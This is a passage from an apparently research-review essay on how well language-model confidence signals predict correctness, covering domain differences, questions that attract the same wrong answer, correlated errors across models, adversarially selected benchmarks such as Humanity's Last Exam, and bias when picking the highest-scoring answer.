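Across four versions of the task, stated confidence correlated negatively with correctness for GPT-4o (−0.273), Grok 4.5 (−0.207) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.143). The correlation was positive for Claude Fable 5 (+0.119) and close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. For the three models with negative correlations, sending low-confidence answers to a human would therefore have caught fewer errors than sending answers picked at random.

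These figures show that a reversal can happen, but not how often. With only three texts, a model that is surest about the one it misreads will have a negative correlation between confidence and accuracy, however often the test is repeated. The reported significance levels also overstate the evidence because they treat the answers within a session as independent. Each author can be matched only once, so one mistake forces another. Most models' confidence varied little, with standard deviations between 5 and 13 points.

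There is better evidence that the models relied on writing style. With the same texts, reminding the models in the prompt that people adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, and telling them that the answers came from a community-college biology exam cut Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%.

### Separating domain from difficulty

None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of domain. MedXpertQA and MedQA differ in accuracy, number of options and source, as well as in the knowledge they require. The trivia and arithmetic questions come from different collections, and the software and authorship studies each cover a single domain with their own models and methods.

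Questions in the same format can differ in difficulty between domains. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), questions from six domains all followed the pattern "Name one X that satisfies Y". Llama-3.1-70B was almost always right about languages and rivers but much less accurate about regions and awards, and it was less confident in the domains where it was less accurate.

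The spread of question difficulty also matters, so matching domains on average accuracy is not enough. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly in each of two domains, and its confidence reflects only how hard a question is.

- In one domain, half the questions are easy (95% correct) and half are hard (45% correct). The AUROC is 0.80.
- In the other, every question has a 70% chance of a correct answer. The AUROC is 0.50.

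The model's confidence works the same way in both domains, but a naive comparison would make it look useful in one and worthless in the other.

A comparison that isolates domain would use one model, one signal and one prompt, with questions from the same source that have the same number of options. Researchers would also pair questions across domains by difficulty, for example by the share of other models that get each one wrong, so that the whole distribution of difficulty matches and not just the average. At 80% accuracy, each domain would need about 425 questions to bring the standard error of a difference in AUROC down to 0.05.

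Even when difficulty is matched, a proxy's validity could differ greatly between domains. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) constructs a case in which a judge model scores half the answers 0.75 and the other half 0.25. In the first domain, 75% of the high-scoring answers and 25% of the low-scoring ones are correct. In the second, these percentages are swapped. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but the AUROC is 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

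The study had too few questions to establish how common such differences are. The AUROC of its eight main judges changed by 0.117 on average from one of the eight domains to another. But each domain had only 40 questions, and AUROCs measured on two sets of that size, with half the answers correct, would differ by about 0.10 by chance alone.

#### The closest comparisons

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) comes closest to the comparison described above. Cacioli gave 33 models the same 1,500 four-option questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, with 250 from each of six subject groups, and used the same prompt throughout to ask for their confidence.

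| Subject group | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The applied group had a reliably higher AUROC than every other group except factual recall. Average difficulty does not explain this lead, because the applied group had the lowest accuracy (82.8%, against 92.2% for humanities). But Cacioli did not match the groups on spread of difficulty, and the applied group includes law, medicine and accounting. If some of those subjects are much easier than others, the mix would raise the group's AUROC, as in the example with easy and hard questions.

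Cacioli offers a different explanation, which he did not test. Applied questions often depend on a specific fact that the model either remembers or doesn't, while on a formal problem the model can follow plausible steps to a wrong answer. The prompt also didn't ask the model to show its working, which may have made confidence less reliable on formal problems in particular.

The subject groups are also rough. If a model's confidence worked well on one subject, it was no more likely to work well on another subject in the same group than on one in a different group. Results for individual models are less reliable still. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on science, but when Cacioli split the questions in half, the median correlation between a model's pattern of strengths in one half and its pattern in the other was only 0.16.

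Proxies also perform poorly on science questions in tests without answer options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much knowing an answer's token probability reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely) that adjusts for overall accuracy. On trivia questions covering six domains, all four small models scored lowest in science and technology (0.08 to 0.26). Three scored highest in popular culture and the fourth in sport (0.28 to 0.35). *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also found the lowest AUROC in science (0.619) and the highest in the arts (0.710). Running the model at higher numerical precision kept the domains in the same order but shrank the gap from 0.091 to 0.037.

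Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared specialties within medicine by testing ten open models on 145 four-option questions from each of six common specialties, including cardiology and paediatrics. Accuracy was similar across the six (83% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1-70B), but they found that the reliability of uncertainty scores still depended on the specialty and the type of question. However, the best models made only about 20 errors per specialty, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07, and only large differences would be detectable. They also tested speech-language pathology, where all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, close to guessing. Because small and large models did equally badly, the cause may be errors in the answer key as well as the difficulty of the subject.

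None of these studies matched questions by difficulty, so the size of the effect of domain alone is unknown. The best available estimate is the gap of about 0.10 between the highest and lowest subject groups in the 33-model comparison. The fall from 0.891 to 0.506 in the medical study is almost four times as large, but all of its questions were about health or biology, so broad subject matter is unlikely to explain most of the fall. The level of expertise, the number of options and the very low accuracy on MedXpertQA are more likely causes, but the study cannot separate their effects.

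## Questions that attract the same wrong answer

Confidence can track how popular an answer is instead of whether it is true. The most popular answer to most questions is also the correct one, but on consensually wrong questions, most people choose the same wrong answer. For example, many people asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia pick Sydney.

### Popularity and truth in human answers

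The psychologist Asher Koriat noticed the problem in 1975, when he asked people to match pairs of opposites from unfamiliar languages with English pairs such as "beautiful" and "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and their accuracy rose from 54% at the lowest confidence rating to 66% at the highest. But when a group does better than chance, the correct match also tends to be the popular one, so confidence could have been following either correctness or popularity. In 1976 Koriat added many word pairs for which people tended to agree on the wrong match, and found that confidence followed popularity.

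Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, repeated the test with general knowledge. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 two-option questions and stated their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. Koriat deliberately included many misleading questions. He classed a question as consensually correct or consensually wrong if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same option, which is more than chance would explain.

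| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Confidence | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensually correct | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | +0.47 |
| Neither | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | +0.04 |
| Consensually wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |
| All | 105 | 58% | 70% | +0.24 |

(The paper gives the first row's accuracy and confidence the other way round, but it also calls the students underconfident on these questions, and only the order shown here fits its overall averages.)

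Gamma is a correlation that pairs each person's right answers with the same person's wrong ones. Leaving out ties, it is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong one does. The gamma of −0.24 means that the wrong answer had the higher confidence in 62% of untied pairs, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.38. Koriat cites a similar result from Brewer and Sampaio, who found a gamma of −0.44 in a test of memory for deceptive sentences.

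The reversal was common among the students but fairly small. Of the 39 who had both right and wrong answers in each class of question, 29 were more confident when wrong on the consensually wrong questions. To compare the classes fairly, Koriat picked 13 consensually correct questions with majorities about as large as those on the consensually wrong ones. Students were 15.8 points more confident in popular answers than in unpopular ones on these 13 questions, but only 4.8 points more confident on the consensually wrong questions.

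If confidence depended only on an answer's popularity, the two gaps should have been about equal, so correctness seems to have affected confidence too. One possible reason is that some people who choose Canberra know it is the capital, while few people have a good reason to choose an unpopular wrong answer.

### Speed and self-consistency

The students did not know what the others had answered, so an answer's popularity must have affected their confidence through some cue they could notice themselves. Koriat tested two such cues.

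The first was speed. Students chose popular answers faster, so right answers came faster than wrong ones on consensually correct questions, and wrong answers came faster on consensually wrong ones. Students were more confident in quick answers on all three classes of question.

The second was self-consistency, the tendency to give the same answer again. When the students took the test a second time, they repeated 86% of majority answers and 77% of minority answers. Their original confidence averaged 72.5% in the answers they later repeated and 56.4% in the ones they changed.

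Both cues work on ordinary questions, where most answers are right. The students relied on them just as much on questions where most people agree on a wrong answer, apparently because they could not tell which questions those were.

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, turned the second cue into a model. A person choosing between two options brings to mind a small sample of considerations, including vague associations and hunches, each favouring one option. The person chooses the option with more support, and is more confident the more one-sided the sample is. People draw their samples from much the same pool, so if most of the pool favours an option, many people will choose it and tend to be confident.

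Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favour option A, and each person samples seven and chooses the option that most of them favour. Then 87% of people will choose A. Of these, 38% will have drawn at least six considerations that favour their choice, compared with 3% of those who choose B. People who choose A will therefore be more confident on average, whether or not A is correct.

The sample size of seven is an assumption. Participants in an earlier study listed about three reasons per question, and Koriat supposed that they had others they could not easily put into words. But the model makes similar predictions with samples of five or nine, and evidence from other tasks supports it. Three students who each did the word-matching task 20 times were more confident when they gave their usual answer to an item than when they gave a different one. Koriat found the same pattern in judgements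 of length and area, and even in social beliefs and attitudes, which have no correct answer.

Koriat uses the model to give another explanation for overconfidence, which is that people report how reliably they would reach an answer, while researchers score them on whether it is true. On 36 of the general-knowledge questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by 12.4 percentage points, but it exceeded the share of other students who gave the same answer by only 6.8 points.

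### When a language model agrees on a wrong answer

Agreement between samples directly measures a language model's self-consistency. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows when it can mislead. With enough samples, agreement approaches the probability of the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Agreement on a wrong answer can therefore be high only if the model gives that same answer most of the time.

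Their result uses a number L for how widely the errors are spread, such that

β ≤ (1 − P(a*)) / L

L is 1 if all the wrong responses give the same answer, and 5 if they are spread evenly over five answers. Since 1 − P(a*) cannot exceed 1, agreement on a wrong answer cannot exceed 1/L, so if agreement is above 1/L, the most common answer must be correct.

A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time could give the same wrong answer whenever it errs, or spread its errors evenly over five wrong answers.

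| | One strong wrong answer | Five weak wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 30% | 30% |
| Probability of each wrong answer | 70% | 14% |
| Most common answer | wrong | correct |
| Agreement, with many samples | 70% | 30% |
| L | 1 | 5 |
| Agreement that guarantees a correct answer | none | above 20% |
| AUROC of agreement within the question | 0 | 1 |

For the last row, each response's score is the share of samples that give the same answer. The model is equally accurate in both columns, but every wrong response scores higher than every correct one in the first column and lower in the second.

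The guarantee assumes many samples. With only five, the chance that at least four agree on a wrong answer is 53% in the first case and 0.9% in the second. The chance that at least four agree on the correct answer is 3% in both. So when four or more samples agree, their answer is correct about 6% of the time in the first case and 78% of the time in the second.

Wrong responses to Koriat's two-option questions always agree, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. Extra options help only if they draw wrong responses away from the most common wrong answer.

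Khanbayov and Kurban measured L by giving three open models questions about charts, with each chart drawn in eight styles from the same data. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. The leading wrong answer therefore typically made up two thirds to three quarters of the wrong responses, which is much closer to all of them agreeing on one answer than to an even split among five.

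Computing L requires the correct answers. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring it on questions with known answers and using 1/L as a threshold on other questions. The median L would give a threshold of 67% to 75%, but the guarantee would not hold for the half of the questions in their sample whose errors were more concentrated than the median.

### Errors that models share

Asking several models avoids this problem only if they make different mistakes. Two models can both get a question wrong but give different answers, so researchers usually count how often two models agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used this measure and found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture.

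The count means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates that rate from each model's error rate and from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match each other.

#### The GPQA audit

Ding looked for recurring confident errors in an audit where 53 people wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. A question counted as confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. For GPT-4.1, 28% of the GPQA questions were confidently wrong for every person who ran them, though on average only two or three people ran each question with a given model. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the share was 11% when it answered directly and 8% when it reasoned step by step first.

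Ding then gave 46 of these questions to three Claude models and compared their wrong answers with GPT-4.1's:

| Claude model | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The first two differences are too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the third. The shared wrong answers also had high agreement within each model, so they were not mostly guesses that happened to match.

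Some of this agreement may come from models' preferences for certain option letters. Ding's chance rates account for how often each model wrongly picks each letter. But when he shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preference was the largest shared pattern in the errors of 24 models after overall skill, though this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

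#### Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is less striking than it sounds, because the paper gives no chance rate and does not explain exactly how the figure was calculated. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, it is automatically 100% when only one model fails. When two fail, random choices among the three wrong options would give 67% on average.

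A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the difference to shared errors. But the vote also gave the weakest models, with accuracies below 60%, the same weight as the strongest. The vote still did much better than the average model, which scored about 75%.

#### A panel of four models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers answer each question once. All four gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and, according to the paper's case study, on none of 530 mathematics questions. Liu concludes that models share misconceptions in science but make scattered errors in mathematics.

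These figures overstate the contrast. Two of the six GPQA answers were correct but in a different format from the answer key. A third gave energy per mole instead of per gram. In at least one clearer case, all four models made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

The paper's main results also differ from its case study on mathematics. The rate of unanimous errors was 0.4% (two questions) on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA, and 4.0% on OlympiadBench, which is harder than MATH-500. The highest rate was 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where Liu suggests that the fixed list of options makes wrong answers coincide.

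Unanimity can also be unreliable even if unanimous errors are rare, because unanimous answers may be rare too. Liu reports 76.9% accuracy for unanimous answers on GPQA, which implies that the panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 questions and wrong on about six of those (23%). On MATH-500, it was unanimous on 85% of the questions and right on 99.5% of those.

### Hard questions and misleading ones

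In Koriat's study, the 57 questions in the "neither" class were hard but not misleading. Students did little better than chance on them, had no strong shared preference, and were equally confident in right and wrong answers. On the consensually wrong questions, accuracy was well below chance, and students were more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

An evaluator who picks the most confident of several answers does no better than picking at random on questions where confidence is flat, and does worse than random on questions where confidence reverses.

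When a question has more than two options, accuracy may not show which kind it is. In the worked example, the model was right 30% of the time in both cases, and only the distribution of its wrong answers differed. An evaluator therefore has to record which wrong answer the model gave as well as whether it was wrong.

Pooling can hide misleading questions, where the popular answer is wrong, as in the earlier example of a masked failure. Suppose every question has two options and the popular answer always has higher confidence. If 10% of the questions are misleading, popular answers are right 90% of the time and unpopular ones 10% of the time, so higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy overall. The pooled relationship reverses only when more than half of the questions are misleading.

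This may be why agreement still correlated with correctness at +0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, even though the model made many confident errors. Below-chance confidence on a whole test, as on MedXpertQA, would require a much higher share of misleading questions or some other cause. Test designers can create such a high share by selecting questions that models fail.

### How common misleading questions are

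The available figures use different definitions, and none is an estimate for the questions that people ordinarily ask.

| Source | Answerers | What counts | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat | 41 students | at least 28 chose the wrong option | 12% |
| *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* | one model, four responses | all gave the same wrong answer | 4% (DeepSeek), 2% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
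| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models | at most three were right | 9% |
| Liu | four models | all gave the same wrong answer | 0% to 14%, depending on the test |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 | confidently wrong in every run | 28% |

Koriat's figure is too high for ordinary questions because he looked for misleading ones. Ding's comes from a hard test and an older model.

Faulty questions and answer keys inflate some of the other figures. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian law questions, but none of the five is clear evidence of a misconception about law. The correct option on two of them was "both" or "none of the above", options that models tend to avoid. One required a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point legal scholars dispute. Ding also found GPQA questions whose marked answers seemed wrong.

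Allowing for this, it seems plausible that a few percent of ordinary knowledge questions attract the same wrong answer, and perhaps 10% or more of questions on hard multiple-choice tests. The share is much larger among the questions a model gets wrong, and this share matters more to an evaluator who uses agreement to find errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement would have missed about a third of these errors, though 17 errors is a very small set.

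### How far the comparison with people goes

The comparison is strongest for agreement between samples, which by definition measures how popular an answer is. It is weaker for stated confidence, because none of these studies of language models repeated the analysis that revealed the reversal in people. Koriat sorted questions into three classes and compared stated confidence in right and wrong answers within each.

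DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.956 on the trivia questions suggests that a model's stated confidence can contain information that self-consistency doesn't. DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer every time on four questions. If it had been as confident in those answers as in a typical correct one, its AUROC could not have been above about 0.78, so it must have been less confident in most of them.

That advantage may not hold generally. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between samples was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating more accurate answers from less accurate ones. Stated confidence also changed with the format of the request.

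Models may also make more similar errors than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a different study. Such correlations depend on the questions, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If the difference is real, agreement among several models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among the same number of people.

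## Tests built from questions that models fail

Few ordinary questions are misleading, but misleading questions can make up much of a test if its designers keep only questions that models get wrong. Researchers call this adversarial selection. It has three steps:

1. Someone writes a question and its answer.
2. One or more reference models try to answer it.
3. If they fail, the question goes into the test. If they succeed, the writer drops or rewrites it.

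Designers build tests from questions that models fail because a test that every strong model passes can't show which is better. But a model can fail a question for several reasons, and this filter keeps the question whatever the reason. The question may be hard or misleading. The answer key may be wrong, so a correct answer is marked as a failure. Or the model may have made an error on a question it usually gets right.

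### How selection changes a proxy

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions. A model has a 90% chance of being marked correct on the easy ones, 20% on the hard ones, 10% on the misleading ones and 0% on those with a wrong answer key. It states 50% confidence on hard questions and 90% on all others. The filter uses either this model alone or four equally good models whose errors are independent within each kind of question.

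| | All submitted | Kept after one model fails | Kept after four models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 70 | 0 |
| Hard | 200 | 160 | 82 |
| Misleading | 70 | 63 | 46 |
| Wrong answer key | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 323 | 158 |
| Accuracy on a new attempt | 68% | 31% | 13% |
| Average confidence | 82% | 70% | 69% |
| Accuracy at 90% confidence | 80% | 43% | 6% |
| Accuracy at 50% confidence | 20% | 20% | 20% |

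The model behaves the same way in all three columns. On the full set, its high-confidence answers are right four times as often as its low-confidence ones, but after four models have screened the questions, they are right less often than the low-confidence ones. The filter removed the easy questions, where high confidence was justified, and kept most of the misleading ones.

Filtering with more models removes easy questions that a model failed by chance, but it also raises the share of kept questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. Questions with wrong keys make up 3% of those submitted, but 9% and then 19% of those kept as more models are used.

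Selection directly raises calibration error. On the attempts used for filtering, accuracy is zero by construction, so the expected calibration error equals mean confidence, which is 69% after filtering with four models. On a new attempt, the model gets some questions right, and its overconfidence is 56 points, compared with 14 on the full set.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known test of this kind, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and two more OpenAI models tried those without images. A question with a short exact answer passed this screening only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice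 question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. Expert review and later corrections reduced these to 2,500 public questions and a private set. The 70,000 attempts probably include several versions of some questions, and each rewrite gives a question another chance to pass by luck. If all the models fail a question together on 5% of tries, at least one of 20 trivial rewordings will get through 64% of the time.

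On the finished exam, the four models that had screened every question scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, with calibration errors of 83% to 89%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers. As in the example, a model that failed a question during screening can answer it correctly on a new attempt.

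Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, give the average confidence behind some of these errors. On GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, o1 was 96% accurate and 100% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam it was 8% accurate and 93% confident. Accuracy fell by 88 points and confidence by only 7, so o1's calibration error of 83% is not far from its mean confidence. (The exam's calibration error is a root mean square, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging. Over the same answers it could not be smaller than the 85-point difference between the averages, so the published figures must come from slightly different calculations.)

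#### Scores since release

On Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top model in late November 2026 had 54.8% accuracy and a 39% calibration error, and the second had 46.5% accuracy and a 20% calibration error. The third appears to have been Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, based on the matching entry in the online encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Calibration error can fall just because accuracy rises. The last column below gives the calibration error each model would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer, which is 100% minus its accuracy.

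| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| Second in November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| First in November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

The leading model's error is less than half of GPT-4o's, mostly because it got more answers right, but it is still close to that of a model that is always certain. The errors of GPT-5 and the second-placed model are well below the values in the last column. The second-placed model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are almost equally accurate, but their errors are 20% and 51%, so the exam's difficulty doesn't fully determine the error.

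A relatively low calibration error may not mean that confidence is useful. Han and colleagues found an error of 34% for o3, far below o1's, but random confidence scores would have given 36%. o3's scores were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, and accuracy did not visibly rise with confidence. On GSM8K, o3 was underconfident, with 97% accuracy and 84% confidence. A model that is less confident everywhere will look better calibrated on any test where its accuracy is low.

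### Models outside the filter

Selecting questions that models fail lowers the scores of the models used for screening the most. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the test keeps the 200 that A fails. A scores 0% if it repeats its answers. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B fails 40 of the 200 and scores 80%, the same as on the full set. If half of B's errors are on questions that A also fails, B scores 50%. The test distorts B's score less than A's, but how much less depends on how many errors they share.

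On Humanity's Last Exam, models that weren't used to screen the questions at first scored about as low as o1, a screening model that scored 8.0%. DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, with a calibration error of 73%. Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, scored 7.8%, with a calibration error of 75%. Either most of the questions were beyond every model of that generation, or the models shared many of their errors. The choice of screening models probably mattered less than their general ability.

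The effect fades as models change. A new model won't necessarily make the same chance errors as earlier models, and it may know things that they didn't. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the top score had reached 48.4% by February 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance*. Part of the rise may instead come from developers' access to the public questions. Errors in the answer keys persist, so they account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

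Designers can also renew the effect by updating a test. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a version of the exam that replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the reserve. If "easy" means easy for current models, this is a second round of selection, and calibration errors on the new version are not comparable with those on the old one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, now lists the original exam as a legacy test in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

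### Two earlier designs

SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, used a much weaker filter. Question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question if at least one answer was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, this rule would keep 59% of questions, and 66% of the answers to those questions would be right. Requiring all four answers to be wrong would keep fewer than 0.2% of questions.

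GPT-4o accordingly got 38.2% of SimpleQA right but only 2.7% of Humanity's Last Exam, although the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty. All the models that Wei and colleagues checked for calibration were overconfident. But the models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, and when they gave the same answer more often over 100 attempts. A proxy can therefore still rise with accuracy on an adversarially selected test.

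To see whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, the researchers also tested Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, fewer than GPT-4o, which they took as a sign that the test was hard in general. However, Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. This second comparison favours Claude because it could skip questions it was unsure of, so the check doesn't rule out an effect from how the questions were selected.

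TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. For 437 of them, the researchers tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded most of those it answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 using what they had learned about the model's mistakes, without testing them on it. Comparing a model's results on the two sets gives some idea of the filter's effect. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't allow this comparison because every question in it went through a filter.

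General comparisons of new models no longer seem to include SimpleQA or TruthfulQA. Artificial Analysis lists neither, even among its legacy tests.

### Representative questions or rare failures

Psychologists disputed the use of selected questions long before language models. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that much of people's apparent overconfidence came from how researchers chose questions.

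In their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. When only one of two large West German cities had a team, that city was the larger in 91% of pairs. A person who has learned this from experience picks the city with the team with 91% confidence, and is right 91% of the time on randomly chosen pairs of this kind. If a test writer picks pairs so that half are exceptions to the rule, accuracy falls to 50% and the same person looks overconfident by 41 points. Test writers tend to choose exceptions. They are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than about Berlin and Rome.

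The researchers tested this on 80 students with two sets of questions. One had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The other contained every pair from a random sample of 25 large West German cities.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, selected | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 |
| City pairs, random | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |

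A second experiment with 97 other students gave a similar contrast. Overconfidence was about 2 to 4 points on random city pairs and 14 to 16 on the selected questions.

The random questions were also easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues then picked 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge ones in difficulty, and the overconfidence came back. This rules out the subject matter as the cause, but it doesn't separate selection from difficulty, because picking questions that students had often got wrong is also a form of selection.

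The students seemed to know that test questions are often tricky. When asked how many of the 50 general-knowledge questions they had got right, they guessed only about one too few on average. On each block of 50 city questions, they guessed about nine too few. Their estimate for a whole test could be accurate even when their confidence in single answers was too high.

Applied to language models, the argument implies that a model's calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam reveals little about how overconfident it is on the questions its users ask. That seems right, but a representative sample of those questions is hard to find. Gigerenzer and colleagues could draw from a list of 65 cities, whereas no list exists of everything people might ask a model. An evaluator could sample from records of actual use, though the sample would represent only that use.

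The main reply is that a safety test should look for rare failures, and random sampling is a poor way to find them. If one question in 1,000 is misleading in a particular way, a random test of 500 questions has a 61% chance of containing none. A system that answers a million questions a day would receive about 1,000 such questions daily, and its users would see wrong answers given with high confidence.

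*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for measuring models' reliability on simple tasks. The researchers chose questions partly because a failure by a strong model would be surprising. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across closely related variants. Selecting questions this way is useful because the aim is to find weaknesses, which an average over ordinary questions would mostly hide.

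Both sides can be right because the two kinds of test measure different things. A test built from questions that models fail can show that high confidence sometimes goes with wrong answers and which kinds of question cause this, but not how often it happens in use, because the test's designers chose the mix of questions. Humanity's Last Exam is an imperfect safety test because its filter admitted questions that were merely very hard as well as ones that mislead models.

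### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Selecting answers can distort a proxy in much the same way as selecting questions does. When a system returns the highest-scoring of several answers, that answer's score tends to be too high, even if the scores are well calibrated over all the answers.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, tested many combinations of a model that generates answers and a verifier, a model that scores them. They first calibrated the scores on individual answers. When the system then picked from 16 candidates, the chosen answers' scores overstated how often they were correct in 111 of 113 combinations. With one verifier, answers that scored between 80% and 90% were correct 92% of the time, but answers in that range that were picked as the best of 32 were correct only 78% of the time. The gap grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

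One cause is noise. Some answers score higher than they deserve, and picking the highest score favours them. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

The other cause is question difficulty, and it works even if the verifier's scores are perfectly calibrated. On an easy question, many candidates score highly, so an answer that scores 87% will often lose to a better one. On a hard question, the same score usually wins. Winners with that score therefore come mostly from hard questions. For example:

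- Half of all answers that score 87% are to easy questions, where they are right 98% of the time. The other half are to hard questions, where they are right 76% of the time. Overall, 87% are right, so the score is calibrated.
- Each competing answer scores lower with a probability of 50% on an easy question and 90% on a hard one.
- With four candidates, the answer must beat three others. The chance is 0.5³ = 12.5% on an easy question and 0.9³ = 72.9% on a hard one.
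- Hard questions then supply 85% of the winners with this score, and only 79% of those winners are right.

Zhuang and colleagues prove a general version. At a fixed score, the winning answer's accuracy can't rise as candidates are added if easier questions tend to get higher scores and if an answer with a given score is at least as likely to be right on an easier question. Their data fit the second condition. Among answers that scored between 80% and 90%, accuracy was 75.6% when the other candidates scored low and 98.3% when they scored high.

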